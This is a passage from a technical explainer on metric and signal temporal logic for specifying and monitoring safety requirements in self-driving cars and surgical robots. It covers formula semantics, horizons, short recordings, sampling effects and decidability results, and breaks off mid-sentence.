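# Metric temporal logic for the safety requirements of autonomous vehicles and surgical robots

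## Requirements about signals and time

Metric temporal logic (MTL) is a formal language for stating what a machine must do and by when. It extends linear temporal logic (LTL), a logic for the order of events, by attaching a time interval to operators such as "always" and "eventually". The related signal temporal logic (STL) adds inequalities over measured quantities such as speed or force. Engineers use these languages to turn safety requirements for self-driving cars, surgical robots and similar machines into formulas that a computer can check against a simulated or recorded run. Ordinary sentences about time are often ambiguous, and whether a run counts as safe can depend on which meaning is chosen.

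### One recording, two verdicts

A rule for self-driving cars may require the ego vehicle (the vehicle being judged) to restore a safe gap within three seconds after another car cuts in ahead. Suppose, for illustration, that a safe gap is at least 25 metres. In one recording, a car cuts in at second 12 and leaves a gap of 14 metres. The ego vehicle brakes, and the gap reaches 25 metres at second 14.5. One second later, the car ahead slows down, and the gap shrinks to 19 metres and stays there. The ego vehicle obeyed the rule if "restore" means only that the gap must reach 25 metres at some moment within the three seconds, but broke it if the gap must also remain safe for, say, five seconds afterwards.

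To specify how long a condition must last, a requirement needs a duration as well as a deadline. Maler and Ničković give an example for an electronic circuit in *Monitoring Properties of Analog and Mixed-Signal Circuits*, where the size of a signal must drop below 1 within 600 time units of a trigger and stay there for at least 300. The cut-in rule sets a deadline for reaching the safe gap but no duration for keeping it.

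The surgical example comes from *VISPEC* (Hoxha, Mavridis and Fainekos, 2015), a paper on a drawing tool for MTL formulas. A robot arm has 40 seconds to bring a needle to a patient's tissue, and the needle's position "once it stops" must lie inside a target region. In the paper's demonstration, the region covers coordinates between 5 and 10 in both directions. Suppose the needle stops at second 18 at (4, 7), outside the region, then moves on and stops at second 31 at (7, 7), inside it. *VISPEC* formalises the sentence as a requirement that at some moment within the 40 seconds the needle has stopped and is in the region, which this movement satisfies. But "once it stops" could also mean "whenever it stops", and then the stop at second 18 is a violation.

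Neither reading of the needle rule is stricter in every case. If the needle never stops, the "some stop" reading fails, but the "every stop" reading holds because the recording contains no stop that could violate it. A team that wants the needle to arrive and never to rest in the wrong place has to write both conditions. The cut-in numbers are invented for illustration, and Hoxha and colleagues wrote the needle formula to demonstrate their tool, without testing a robot against it.

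The car and the surgical robot are both cyber-physical systems, machines in which software controls physical parts. Bartocci, Deshmukh and colleagues (2018) use the term more broadly in their survey, *Specification-Based Monitoring of Cyber-Physical Systems*, to include biological systems with an embedded computer. A signal is a quantity that changes over time in such a system, such as the gap to the next car or either of the needle's two coordinates. Some signals have only two values, such as whether the needle has stopped. A trace is the record of all signals over one run, and in practice it is usually a list of timed samples. One sample might record that at second 14.5 the gap was 25 metres and the brake was on.

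A predicate is a yes-or-no statement about the signals at one moment, such as "the gap is at least 25 metres" or "the needle is inside the region", so anyone can check it from a single row of the trace. Two engineers who disagree about the cut-in recording would still agree on the truth of every predicate in every row. They disagree about how the rows must relate to each other over time, and temporal logic is designed to state such requirements exactly.

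### Why the order of events is not enough

LTL describes the order of events along a trace but not the time between them. In LTL the cut-in rule becomes "always, if a car cuts in, then eventually the gap is safe". An ego vehicle satisfies this formula whether it brakes after one second or after ten. Bouyer, Laroussinie and colleagues (2017) explain in *Timed Temporal Logics* that standard temporal logics in general can express the relative order of events but not their distance in time. In their example, no such logic can express the rule that a repair must follow every problem within five minutes.

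In proofs about programs, logicians often treat a run as endless, so no finite wait can refute "eventually". But a recording ends, and Bartocci and colleagues count "eventually" as false if the awaited event has not occurred by then. Under this convention, the verdict on the cut-in recording depends on when someone switched the recorder off. The same drive counts as a violation if the recording ends at second 14, but not if it ends at second 15.

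LTL can express a duration by counting samples with its "next" operator, which means "at the next step". Bartocci and colleagues write a response required after two or three steps as "next, next, response, or next, next, next, response". At ten samples per second, three seconds is thirty steps, so the cut-in rule written this way uses "next" 465 times, or thirty times if the operators are nested to avoid repetition. The formula also becomes wrong if an engineer changes the sampling rate. Counting doesn't work for a quantity that varies continuously, because there is always another moment between any two, so there is no next moment. Writing the interval directly on the operator, as in "eventually, within 0 to 3 seconds", avoids these problems.

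### From programs to signals

*The Temporal Logic of Programs* (Pnueli, 1977) introduced temporal logic to computer science. Most methods for proving programs correct at the time dealt with programs that start, compute a result and halt. An operating system is meant to keep running, and it behaves correctly if it responds to requests as they arrive. Pnueli reduced correctness to two notions. Invariance means that a property holds throughout a run, and eventuality means that whenever one situation arises, another will follow. To reason about them, he adapted tense logic, a branch of philosophical logic. A force limit on a surgical robot is an invariance, and the cut-in rule is an eventuality with a deadline.

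Pnueli knowingly left out deadlines. He wrote that beyond statements about one event preceding another, there are questions of how quickly a system responds, such as whether it does so within ten milliseconds or ten seconds, but he confined the paper to the simpler cases. Earlier work had proposed a real-time clock for such reasoning, which Pnueli thought too powerful for the purpose. His framework extended in principle to programs that drive robots, provided the system evolves in discrete steps. Leaving out deadlines mattered little for the correctness of an operating system, but a car moving at 30 metres per second travels another 30 metres for each second its response is delayed.

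In 1990, Koymans introduced metric temporal logic, which adds a measure of time to temporal logic's ordering of events. Its models include a function that gives the distance between two moments, and each temporal operator can take a time interval, so that "eventually" can include an interval within which the event has to occur.

*The Benefits of Relaxing Punctuality* (Alur, Feder and Henzinger, first version 1991, full version 1996) examines formulas such as "every request gets a response precisely five time units later". If a logic over continuous time allows such formulas, no algorithm can decide for every formula whether some behaviour satisfies it. The paper therefore introduces metric interval temporal logic (MITL), which forbids intervals consisting of a single point. An MITL formula cannot require a response after exactly 5 time units, but it can require one after more than 4.9 and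 less than 5.1, and the window can be made as narrow as desired. This restriction makes the question decidable, and Alur and colleagues derived a method for proving automatically that a model with clocks meets its timing requirements. The restriction barely limits safety rules of the kind in this section. The paper's typical example of an MITL requirement, a response within three time units, has exactly the same form as the cut-in rule.

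All these logics still started from statements that are true or false at each moment, but a gap in metres is a continuous value. In *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals*, Maler and Nickovic (2004) introduced the language now known as STL, which takes a part of MITL with bounded intervals and adds a fixed mapping from continuous values to true-or-false statements. The need came from chip design. *Checking Timed and Hybrid Properties* (Ničković, 2008) describes engineers who checked circuits with mixed analogue and digital parts using ad hoc tools and hand-written scripts, while simulating a few nanoseconds of circuit behaviour could take hours or days. Ničković's own case studies were a flash memory cell and a memory interface. According to Bartocci and colleagues, the fields that have since adopted STL include robotics, control engineering and biomedicine.

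### How MTL and STL differ

The simpler reading of the cut-in rule shows how the three logics differ. In the formulas below, G means "always", F means "eventually", and the arrow means "if … then".

| Logic | The cut-in rule | What a checker needs from the trace |
|---|---|---|
| LTL | G (cut-in → F safe-gap) | the order in which the gap becomes safe or unsafe |
| MTL | G (cut-in → F[0,3] safe-gap) | the same, with times |
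| STL | G (cut-in → F[0,3] (gap ≥ 25)) | the gap in metres, with times |

In MTL proper, "safe-gap" is a proposition, so somebody has to decide outside the formula what counts as safe and label the trace accordingly. STL puts the threshold in the formula, where readers can see and dispute it. If the labelling uses the same 25-metre threshold, the MTL and STL formulas hold on the same traces. However, the labelling loses information about how far a gap fell short, because gaps of 24.9 metres and 2 metres are both labelled "not safe".

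The names MTL and STL overlap a good deal in the literature. Hoxha and colleagues call their language MTL, but its formulas contain inequalities such as "speed > 100", which would make it STL by the definition above. Mamouras, Chattopadhyay and Wang also use "MTL" for a logic over continuous-time signals in which a formula can have a real number as its value. Accounts of STL's origins also differ. Bartocci and colleagues present it as LTL plus continuous time and numerical predicates, and on the next page as an extension of MTL, while Ničković starts from MITL. STL was originally restricted to bounded intervals, but the later overview by Maler and Ničković allows intervals without an upper end. In *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026) describe MTL as LTL with explicit time intervals, or equally as STL with its threshold predicates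 replaced by propositions. In practice, the predicates in a paper's formulas are a better guide to its logic than the name in its title. Here, "MTL" refers to the whole family, and "STL" appears where a source uses it.

### From a sentence to a verdict

Whichever name they use, engineers put the logic to work in the same sequence of steps. It begins with a written requirement. Hoxha and colleagues take another one from the surgical literature: except while puncturing, the robot must keep its force on the patient below a threshold. Someone then translates the sentence into a formula, a step at which even experts make mistakes. With an operation time of 30 seconds and a threshold of 10, Hoxha and colleagues arrive at

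G[0,30] (not puncturing → force ≤ 10).

A program then evaluates the formula on a trace from a simulator or a real machine and returns a verdict. With a limit of 10, the formula holds if the force outside the puncturing step peaks at 8.5 and fails if it peaks at 11. Because the threshold is part of the formula, the program can also return a margin, which researchers call robustness. Its sign gives the verdict and its size gives the distance from the limit, so it would be 1.5 for the first trace and −1 for the second.

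In testing, engineers run a simulated system through many situations and check each trace. Engineers can use the margin to search more effectively than by trying situations at random, because a run that almost broke the rule suggests where to look for one that does. Such an automated search for a violating run is called falsification. Ničković contrasts proof, which establishes that every behaviour of a model satisfies the formula, with checking a trace, which establishes this for that behaviour alone. A monitor is a program that checks traces, either afterwards on a stored file or live, so that it can alert an operator while there is still time to act.

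Bartocci and colleagues doubt that engineers can prove the safety of a machine that can kill someone. For a simple program or a digital circuit, engineers have a practically exact model and can cover all classes of behaviour. No such model exists for the world that a car on a road or a needle in tissue interacts with, and Bartocci and colleagues consider complete formal verification of such systems "impossible, if not meaningless". They report that safety has been proved only for small instances. A proof about a simplified braking controller may still be useful, but it applies to the vehicle only as far as the model matches the vehicle.

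The same caution applies to traces. Most of the methods that Bartocci and colleagues survey were developed for simulated runs during design, although many also work on real machines. A formula gives the same verdict on identical force signals, whether they come from a simulator or from a sensor in an operating theatre. The reliability of that verdict depends on how accurately the simulator models the tissue or the sensor measures the force.

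## What metric temporal logic formulas say

MTL has a separate formula for each of the two readings of the cut-in rule:

G (cut-in → F[0,3] (gap ≥ 25))

G (cut-in → F[0,3] G[0,5] (gap ≥ 25))

The second formula also requires the gap to stay safe for five seconds. The gap did not stay safe that long in the cut-in recording, so the recording satisfies the first formula but not the second. A few short rules determine whether a recording satisfies a formula.

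### Grammar and truth conditions

The smallest formula is a predicate, such as "gap ≥ 25". Three constructions turn small formulas into larger ones. If φ and ψ are formulas, then so are "not φ", "φ and ψ" and "φ U[a,b] ψ", where U stands for "until" and the interval runs from a to b time units. In compact notation, the grammar is

φ ::= predicate | not φ | φ and φ | φ U[a,b] φ

The truth conditions specify when each kind of formula holds at a moment t. Tumova and colleagues give them as follows for STL:

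- A predicate holds at t if the signal values at t make it true.
- "not φ" holds at t if φ does not hold at t.
- "φ and ψ" holds at t if both φ and ψ hold at t.
- "φ U[a,b] ψ" holds at t if ψ holds at some moment t′ between t + a and t + b, and φ holds at every moment from t up to, but not including, t′.

A trace satisfies a formula if the formula holds at time zero.

"Until" is the only construction that refers to later moments. Suppose a surgical robot must make its needle perpendicular, or "aligned", within ten seconds and keep its force on the tissue at or below 2 until then. The formula is (force ≤ 2) U[0,10] aligned. It holds if the needle is aligned at second 6 and the force stays low until then. It fails if the force reaches 3 at second 4, before the needle is aligned. It also fails if the needle is never aligned, even if the force stays low.

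Definitions of "until" differ in how they treat the first and last moments. Yu, Lee and Bae (2026), in *Unfolding Continuous Time*, require φ to hold at t′ also, so a force that jumps above 2 at the moment of alignment would violate their version. Bartocci and colleagues use a "strict" until, which covers only what happens after the present moment. These differences rarely matter for a rule with a deadline of several seconds, but they matter for instantaneous events.

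The remaining operators are abbreviations. "φ or ψ" means that φ and ψ are not both false, and "φ → ψ" means "not φ, or ψ", so an implication holds whenever its condition is false. F[a,b] φ abbreviates "true U[a,b] φ". Since "true" always holds, this requires only that φ holds at some moment in the interval. G[a,b] φ abbreviates "not F[a,b] not φ", which means that φ holds at every moment in the interval.

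The interval always counts from the moment at which the operator is evaluated, and it need not start at zero. Roop, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Synchronous Signal Temporal Logic for Decidable Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, use a simulated heart in which a beat of the upper chambers must lead to a beat of the lower chambers 180 to 240 milliseconds later. They write this as

G (atrial > threshold → F[0.180,0.240] (ventricular > threshold)).

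If the lower chambers respond only once, after 100 milliseconds, the formula fails, because the window has not yet opened.

Every part of a formula is true or false at each moment, so a program can evaluate the innermost parts first and work outward. In the cut-in recording, G[0,5] (gap ≥ 25) is false at every moment from second 12 to second 15, because the gap never stays at 25 or more for five seconds. F[0,3] G[0,5] (gap ≥ 25) is therefore false at second 12, when the car cuts in, which makes the whole formula false.

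Many versions of the logic also have operators that refer to the past. "φ S[a,b] ψ", read "φ since ψ", holds at t if ψ held at some moment between b and a time units ago and φ has held ever since. The abbreviations O and H are the past counterparts of F and G. O[a,b] φ ("once") means that φ held at some moment in the past interval, and H[a,b] φ ("historically") means that it held throughout. For example, G (hard-braking → O[0,2] cut-in) forbids the ego vehicle from braking hard unless a car cut in during the previous two seconds. A program can evaluate the part after the arrow immediately, because that part depends only on what has already happened.

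### Eight classes of requirement

Hoxha and colleagues sort the requirements their drawing tool covers into eight classes. In the table, N and M stand for any temporal operator, and "rpm" is a car's engine speed. Of the rows without N or M, the first six use formulas from *VISPEC*, and the other two use formulas written for tasks that the paper describes in words. All eight are illustrations, and none comes from a test on a vehicle.

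| Class | Form | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | G φ | G[0,36] (rpm < 4000) |
| Reachability | F φ | F[0,39] (speed > 100) |
| Stabilization | F G φ | F[0,30] G[0,10] (speed > 100) |
| Recurrence | G F φ | G[0,30] F[0,10] (speed > 100) |
| Implication | φ → ψ | F[0,40] (speed > 100) → F[0,30] (rpm > 3000) |
| Reactive response | N (φ → M ψ) | G[0,40] (speed > 80 → G[0,30] (rpm > 4000)) |
| Conjunction | φ and ψ | G[0,40] (speed < 100) and G[0,40] (rpm < 4000) |
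| Non-strict sequencing | N (φ and M ψ) | F[0,40] (speed > 80 and G[0,30] (rpm > 4000)) |

The simplest formulas are safety, which requires that something always holds, and reachability, which requires that it holds at least once. Stabilization and recurrence combine the same two operators in opposite orders. Suppose a car drives at 110 from second 12 to second 23 and at 60 the rest of the time. This trace satisfies the stabilization formula, because the speed stays above 100 for the ten seconds that start at second 12. It violates the recurrence formula, because the speed never exceeds 100 in the first ten seconds. Now suppose a car exceeds 100 for one second at a time, starting at seconds 8, 17, 26 and 35. This trace satisfies recurrence, because the car never goes more than ten seconds without exceeding 100, but it violates stabilization, because the speed never stays above 100 for ten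 seconds.

Hoxha and colleagues describe stabilization as a condition that becomes true and stays true from then on, which is accurate for operators without intervals. With the interval [0,10], the speed has to stay above 100 for only ten seconds, so the car in the first trace satisfies the formula even though it later slows to 60. An engineer who wants a value to settle permanently has to make the inner interval cover the rest of the run.

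Negating a formula from one of these two classes gives a formula in the other. For example, G[0,30] F[0,10] (speed > 100) requires that, from every moment in the first 30 seconds, the speed exceeds 100 within ten seconds. If a trace violates this requirement, then at some moment in the first 30 seconds a ten-second stretch begins in which the speed never exceeds 100. In symbols, "not G[0,30] F[0,10] (speed > 100)" is equivalent to F[0,30] G[0,10] (speed ≤ 100). The second formula is useful when searching for violations because it describes exactly the traces that violate the requirement.

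"Always a, and always b" means the same as "always both", but "eventually a, and eventually b" is weaker than "eventually both", because a and b may hold at different moments. For example, the formula F[0,40] (stopped) and F[0,40] (in region) is satisfied even if the surgical needle passes through the target region without stopping and then stops elsewhere. Hoxha and colleagues avoid this by putting both predicates under a single F.

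Choosing F where a requirement needs G can defeat its purpose. Roop and colleagues have a second heart formula, meant to prevent premature beats of the lower chambers:

G (ventricular > threshold → F[0.6,1.0] (ventricular ≤ threshold)).

The formula requires only that the signal be at or below the threshold at some moment between 0.6 and 1 second after each beat. A heart that beats every 0.3 seconds satisfies it, as long as the signal drops between beats. If a beat lasts less than 0.1 seconds, replacing the F part with G[0.1,0.6] (ventricular ≤ threshold) would forbid the early beats.

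### When each clock starts

The implication formula in the table and a reactive response can look alike in English, since both say roughly "if the car goes fast, the engine speed rises within 30 seconds". They measure the 30 seconds from different moments:

F[0,40] (speed > 100) → F[0,30] (rpm > 3000)

G[0,40] (speed > 100 → F[0,30] (rpm > 3000))

In the implication, both intervals start at time zero. In the reactive response, F[0,30] is inside G, so a new interval starts at each moment when the speed exceeds 100.

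Suppose the engine exceeds 3000 rpm only around second 5, and the car exceeds 100 only around second 35. The implication holds because each event happened within its own interval, even though the engine event came 30 seconds first. The reactive response fails because the engine does not exceed 3000 rpm after the car exceeds 100. Suppose instead that the car exceeds 100 only around second 20 and the engine exceeds 3000 rpm only around second 31. The implication fails because second 31 is too late when counted from zero, while the reactive response holds because the engine exceeded 3000 rpm 11 seconds after the car exceeded 100. Most rules about reacting to an event, including the cut-in rule, need the reactive response form.

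An implication inside G also differs from a conjunction inside F, as the last pair shows:

G[0,40] (speed > 80 → G[0,30] (rpm > 4000))

F[0,40] (speed > 80 and G[0,30] (rpm > 4000))

The first formula requires the engine speed to stay high after every moment at which the car is faster than 80. The second requires the car to exceed 80 at least once, and the engine speed to stay high after at least one such moment. If the car never exceeds 80, the first formula holds and the second fails. If the car briefly exceeds 80 at seconds 5 and 38, and the engine stays above 4000 rpm only from second 5 to second 36, the second formula holds because of the moment at second 5, and the first fails because of the moment at second 38. The two readings of the needle rule differ in the same way. "Every stop is in the region" is G[0,40] (stopped → in region), and "some stop is in the region" is F[0,40] (stopped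 and in region).

An implication holds vacuously when its condition never becomes true. A cut-in rule holds vacuously on an empty road, so the drive provides no evidence about how the vehicle reacts. Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković (2025) address this in *RTAMT*, a paper on a monitoring library, with a version of STL that separates input signals from output signals. In one example, a system must grant each request within five time units, but no request arrives. The ordinary evaluation reports success, while the extended one also shows that the input never tested the requirement.

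"Until" can express order without any deadline. Tumova and colleagues write "first a, then b, then c" as

(not c U b) and (not b U a),

meaning that c does not happen before b, and b does not happen before a. For a robot that performs a puncture, a could be reaching the site, b aligning the needle and c puncturing. Because "until" requires its second part to happen, the formula also fails if the robot never reaches the site or never aligns the needle. It does not require the puncture itself.

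### Being over 80 and going over 80

As Hoxha and colleagues word the task behind the reactive-response formula, if the speed "goes over 80" in the first 40 seconds, the engine speed should be over 4000 for the next 30 seconds. Going over 80 happens at one moment, but the predicate "speed > 80" remains true for as long as the speed stays above 80.

Suppose the car passes 80 at second 10 and drives at 90 for the next minute, and the engine speed stays above 4000 rpm until second 45. Under the sentence, the car has met the requirement by second 40. But the formula restarts the 30-second requirement at each moment when the speed is above 80. The last 30-second period runs from second 40 to second 70, so the drop in engine speed after second 45 violates the formula.

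To express a crossing, engineers use a "rising edge", written with an upward arrow. Yamaguchi and colleagues define ↑φ for sampled signals as "φ holds now and did not hold at the previous sample". The sentence then becomes

G[0,40] (↑(speed > 80) → G[0,30] (rpm > 4000)),

and the trace above satisfies it. The choice also matters at the start of a recording. If the car is already driving at 90 when the recorder starts, the state is true from the first sample, but there is no crossing and hence no obligation.

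Continuous time has no previous sample, so a rising edge needs a different definition. Bartocci and colleagues define it as a moment when φ holds and was false just before, or when φ is false and holds just afterwards. The second case is necessary because a speed that rises smoothly through 80 is exactly 80 at the crossing, where "speed > 80" is still false. The definition relies on their strict "until". With the "until" of Tumova and colleagues, "φ U true" holds for any φ because "true" already holds at the present moment, so the formula doesn't constrain what comes next.

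### How much signal a formula needs

The horizon of a formula is how far beyond the current moment a trace must run before the formula can be decided. Renganathan (2026), in *Temporal-Logical Stochastic Processes*, computes it from the formula's structure. A predicate has horizon zero, since it depends only on the present. Negation leaves the horizon unchanged. "And" and "or" take the larger horizon of their two parts. G[a,b] and F[a,b] add b to the horizon of the formula inside them, because that formula may have to be evaluated as late as b time units from now. Yamaguchi and colleagues add the rule for "until", which takes the larger horizon of its two parts and adds b.

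Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, work through a more complicated case:

(p1 U[1,2] p2 or p3 U[3,4] p4) U[4,6] (p5 U[0,1] p6).

The inner untils have horizons 2, 4 and 1. The largest is 4, and the outer until adds 6, so evaluating the formula requires 10 time units of signal.

Hoxha and colleagues give a quadcopter formula whose horizon is easy to overlook. If the aircraft comes within a distance of 5 of its target region, its speed has to stay below 10 for the next 20 seconds. Assuming 40 seconds of operation, they write

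G[0,40] (distance < 5 → G[0,20] (speed < 10)).

The horizon is the recording length that suffices to evaluate the formula on every possible trace. Here it is 40 + 20 = 60 seconds, which is longer than the assumed flight. If the quadcopter comes within range at second 35, the formula limits its speed until second 55, so a 40-second recording cannot confirm that the aircraft kept to the limit. A shorter recording is sometimes enough. For example, a violation is certain if the quadcopter comes within range at second 10 and flies too fast at second 15.

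Engineers can either record for longer or shorten the outer interval. *Tractable Reinforcement Learning of Signal Temporal Logic Objectives* (2020) shortens the interval for a robot that must visit regions A and B every 3 minutes during a 10-minute mission. Its formula is G[0,7] (F[0,3] A and F[0,3] B), which has a horizon of 10 minutes. The last three-minute wait begins at minute 7, so the formula still covers the whole mission. The quadcopter formula would become G[0,20] (distance < 5 → G[0,20] (speed < 10)), but this version imposes no speed limit if the aircraft first comes within range at second 25.

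An operator without an upper time limit has no finite horizon. The G at the front of the cut-in formula covers all later cut-ins, so no recording of a drive can fully confirm the formula. For a 60-second recording, changing the outer operator to G[0,57] leaves room for the three-second deadline after the last cut-in it covers.

### Recordings that end too early

Recordings often stop before a formula's horizon, and researchers have several conventions for judging the formula when this happens. In one example, a car cuts in at second 59 of a 60-second drive, and the gap is still 14 metres when the recording ends. In another, a quadcopter comes within range of its target at second 35 of a 40-second flight and stays below the speed limit until the recording ends. The table shows the verdict under each convention for F[0,3] (gap ≥ 25) at second 59 and G[0,20] (speed < 10) at second 35.

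| Convention | Gap not yet restored | Speed limit kept so far |
|---|---|---|
| Consider only moments inside the recording | fails | holds |
| Weak: some continuation would satisfy the formula | holds | holds |
| Strong: every continuation would satisfy the formula | fails | fails |
| Assume the last values continue for ever | fails | holds |
| Require a trace as long as the horizon | no verdict | no verdict |

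Bartocci et al. and Yu et al. both define STL with the first convention. If a recording ends before a formula's time window does, an F ("eventually") requirement that has not yet been met counts as violated, as in the cut-in recording that ends at second 14, while a G ("always") requirement that has not yet been broken counts as satisfied.

Under the weak view, the requirement counts as met in both cases. *Synthesizing Efficiently Monitorable Formulas in Metric Temporal Logic* (2023) adopts a version of this view by counting every formula as true at any moment past the end of the trace, so "the gap is safe" and "the gap is unsafe" are both true there. The strong view is the most cautious and suits a team that wants to count a requirement as met only when nothing later could change the verdict.

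Bartocci and colleagues hold the last value in an algorithm for stored traces. This gives the same verdicts as the first convention in these two cases, but not always. For example, F[2,3] (gap ≥ 25) at second 59 covers seconds 61 to 62, entirely after the recording ends. The first convention makes the formula false because there is no moment to check. If the gap is 30 metres at the end of the recording, holding the last value makes the formula true.

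Some papers give no verdict on short traces. *A Program Logic to Verify Signal Temporal Logic Specifications of Hybrid Systems* (2021) requires every trace to be at least as long as its formula needs, and calls it "intuitively nonsensical" to judge a formula on a shorter one. *Protected Cores Are Not Enough* (2026) defines truth only for endless streams of events and assigns no truth value to the finite part seen so far. Live monitors can instead report "unknown" until more data arrive. Any of these conventions can work for a test report, but a pass rate means little unless the report names the convention, because the same recordings can pass under one and fail under another.

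### What happens between samples

A sensor records the force on a patient's tissue only at separate moments, so the trace can miss a violation that occurs between samples. Suppose a surgical robot must satisfy the rule G[0,30] (not puncturing → force ≤ 10) and samples the force ten times per second. Outside the puncturing step, the sensor reads 8.1 at second 7.4 and 8.3 at second 7.5, but the force jumps to 14 from second 7.42 to second 7.46.

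MTL has two semantics, or ways of assigning truth values, that treat this case differently. *On the Expressiveness and Monitoring of Metric Temporal Logic* (Ho, Ouaknine and Worrell, 2019) explains that the pointwise semantics treats a run as a sequence of timestamped snapshots, and that "always" and "eventually" range only over those snapshots. The continuous semantics treats a run as a signal with a value at every instant. If all the other samples are below the limit, the force rule holds under the pointwise semantics but fails under the continuous semantics applied to the real force.

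Switching a program to the continuous semantics doesn't recover the spike, because a program that reads a stored trace has to fill in the values between samples. Yamaguchi and colleagues' continuous-time version, for example, assumes that each value stays constant until the next sample. Under that assumption, the reconstructed force stays at 8.1 from second 7.4 to second 7.5, so the rule again holds. Only a faster sensor, or knowledge of how quickly the force can change, would help.

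The two semantics can also disagree about timing when no value is missing. *Querying Log Data with Metric Temporal Logic* (2017) gives the formula G[1,1] false, which requires false to hold exactly one time unit from now. This is impossible on a continuous signal without an end. Under the pointwise semantics, the formula holds at any snapshot with no other snapshot exactly one time unit later, because there is nothing to check. Ho and colleagues give an example of the opposite disagreement, F F[1,1] p, which means that at some moment p is exactly one time unit away. If p occurs but no snapshot comes exactly one time unit before it, the formula can hold under the continuous semantics and fail under the pointwise semantics.

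Gaps in the data can therefore make a safety rule pass. Fainekos and Pappas point out that G[1,2] p is true for any signal if no sample falls between times 1 and 2. A force sensor that drops out for a second could cause this. To prevent empty intervals, they require the longest gap between samples to be less than a third of the shortest interval in the formula. The heart formula has a window of 60 milliseconds, so its samples must be less than 20 milliseconds apart. A single-point interval can never meet this condition.

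Even when every interval contains samples, the signal can spike between them, so Fainekos and Pappas also require a limit on how much it can change from one sample to the next. If the force can change by at most 30 units per second, it can change by at most 3 in a tenth of a second, so if no sample exceeds 7, the force never exceeds 10. Their method also adds a safety margin to the timing by shortening the intervals of "eventually" and lengthening those of "always" by one sampling step at each end. At ten samples per second, F[0,3] becomes F[0.1,2.9]. If the stricter formula holds on the samples by a large enough margin, the original holds on the continuous signal.

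Furia and Rossi (2009), in *A Theory of Sampling for Continuous-time Metric Temporal Logic*, instead require each combination of the predicates' truth values to last at least one sampling period. The spike breaks this condition because the force exceeds the limit for only 0.04 seconds and the samples are 0.1 seconds apart. Their main results cover formulas without nested temporal operators, after an adjustment to the formula. They already require a formula to hold at all times, so the cut-in rule does not need the G at the front. Without that G, the simpler reading of the rule has only one temporal operator and is covered, but F[0,3] G[0,5] (gap ≥ 25) nests two and is not.

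Roop and colleagues assume that a signal stays constant between samples, and prove that the sampled and continuous verdicts then agree. In their heart example, with 1000 samples per second, the upper chambers beat at sample 625. The program has to check samples 805 to 865 for a response, and finds one at about 835. For signals that do vary between samples, they suggest the Nyquist criterion from signal processing, which requires more than two samples per cycle of the signal's fastest component. They say this ensures that no relevant change goes unnoticed, but samples that meet the criterion can still miss a threshold crossing. For example, a sine wave with a peak of 11, sampled 2.5 times per cycle, meets the criterion, yet its samples may never exceed 8.9, so the wave would appear to stay within a limit of 10.

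Sampling can also change a deadline. Roop and colleagues convert times to whole numbers of samples by rounding down. With a sample every 50 milliseconds, "within 80 milliseconds" becomes "within one sample", which is a deadline of 50 milliseconds. A response after 70 milliseconds meets the written requirement but first appears in the sample at 100 milliseconds, so the program reports a violation.

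## What the logic cannot express

Some requirements are hard to handle in MTL whichever operators an engineer chooses. No STL formula can limit the size of a tremor in a surgical instrument's tip, because that size is the difference between positions at two moments and a predicate can refer to only one. A formula can limit the total time that a sampled force stays above a threshold, but it needs thousands of parts. The rule "every command gets an answer exactly five seconds later" is short to write, but no algorithm can decide, for every formula with such exact delays, whether any behaviour satisfies it.

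### Questions that no algorithm can answer

A formula is satisfiable if at least one trace satisfies it. Checking satisfiability can reveal contradictory requirements. For example, "an alarm follows every fault within two seconds" and "no alarm sounds in the three seconds after a fault" conflict whenever a fault occurs. The pair is still satisfiable, because a trace without faults satisfies both, so an engineer has to add "F fault" (a fault eventually occurs) to expose the conflict.

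Model checking tests whether every behaviour of a model satisfies a formula. The model is often a timed automaton, which moves between a finite number of states and has clocks that measure delays. An algorithm can always decide whether such a model can reach a given state, and Bouyer and colleagues note that the model checker Uppaal reduces nearly all the properties it checks to such questions. Model checking is undecidable for full MTL, meaning that no program gives the right answer for every model and every formula.

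Hunter, Ouaknine and Worrell (2012), in *Expressive Completeness for Metric Temporal Logic*, trace the difficulty to exact delays. The formula G (p → F[5,5] p) requires each event p to recur exactly five seconds later. Any number of events can fit into five seconds of continuous time, and all of them must recur, so a run can store an unlimited amount of information. A formula can therefore describe a channel machine, which is a controller with finitely many states and a queue of messages that can grow without limit. The formula treats the messages as events and makes each unread message recur exactly five seconds later. According to *On Termination for Faulty Channel Machines* (2008), channel machines are as powerful as any computer, so no algorithm can predict in general whether one will stop. It follows that no algorithm can decide satisfiability for all such formulas, because it would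 also predict whether the machine stops.

An interval such as [4.9,5.1] makes this memory unreliable. If two identical messages are 0.05 seconds apart, a single event five seconds later can match both, and different messages can swap places. A decision procedure also has less to track. Once "p held between 4.9 and 5.1 seconds ago" becomes true, it stays true for at least 0.2 seconds, so it can become true only about 26 times in 5.1 seconds, however often p occurs. A fixed number of clocks can therefore track it. This is why metric interval temporal logic, which forbids single-point intervals, is decidable. Alur and colleagues proved its satisfiability problem EXPSPACE-complete, so in the worst case the memory needed grows exponentially with the length of the formula.

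For full MTL, whether satisfiability is decidable also depends on the kind of run. Over timed words (sequences of timestamped snapshots), a formula with only future operators can require every message to reappear five seconds later, but it cannot rule out extra messages, because there may be no snapshot five seconds earlier at which to forbid them. Satisfiability is decidable over finite timed words, but *On the decidability and complexity of Metric Temporal Logic over finite words* proves that its complexity is non-primitive recursive, meaning that the running time outgrows any function a program can compute using only loops whose lengths are fixed in advance. Over infinite timed words, the problem is undecidable. On continuous signals, a formula can forbid extra messages at every instant, and Bouyer, Chevalier and Markey report in *On the Expressiveness of TPTL and MTL* that satisfiability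 is then undecidable even for finite runs.

These results concern the language as a whole, and many individual formulas are easier to check. If a rule consists of G followed by a formula whose intervals all have finite upper bounds, an algorithm can check it against a timed automaton, even if the formula contains exact delays.

Checking one finite recording is still easy, because the program doesn't have to consider other behaviours and computes one verdict per subformula per sample. Boufaied, Jukss and colleagues report in *Signal-Based Properties of Cyber-Physical Systems* that the amount of computation for STL is proportional to the number of subformulas times the number of intervals on which the signal is defined. The formula G (cut-in → F[0,3] G[0,5] (gap ≥ 25)) has six subformulas, and an hour of driving at ten samples per second has 36,000 samples, which makes 216,000 verdicts. For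 F[5,5], the program looks 50 samples ahead. This doesn't settle whether a live monitor can ever reach a verdict.

### Several events under one deadline

Suppose that within five seconds of a fault, a surgical robot must raise an alarm and then enter a failsafe mode. The obvious formula is

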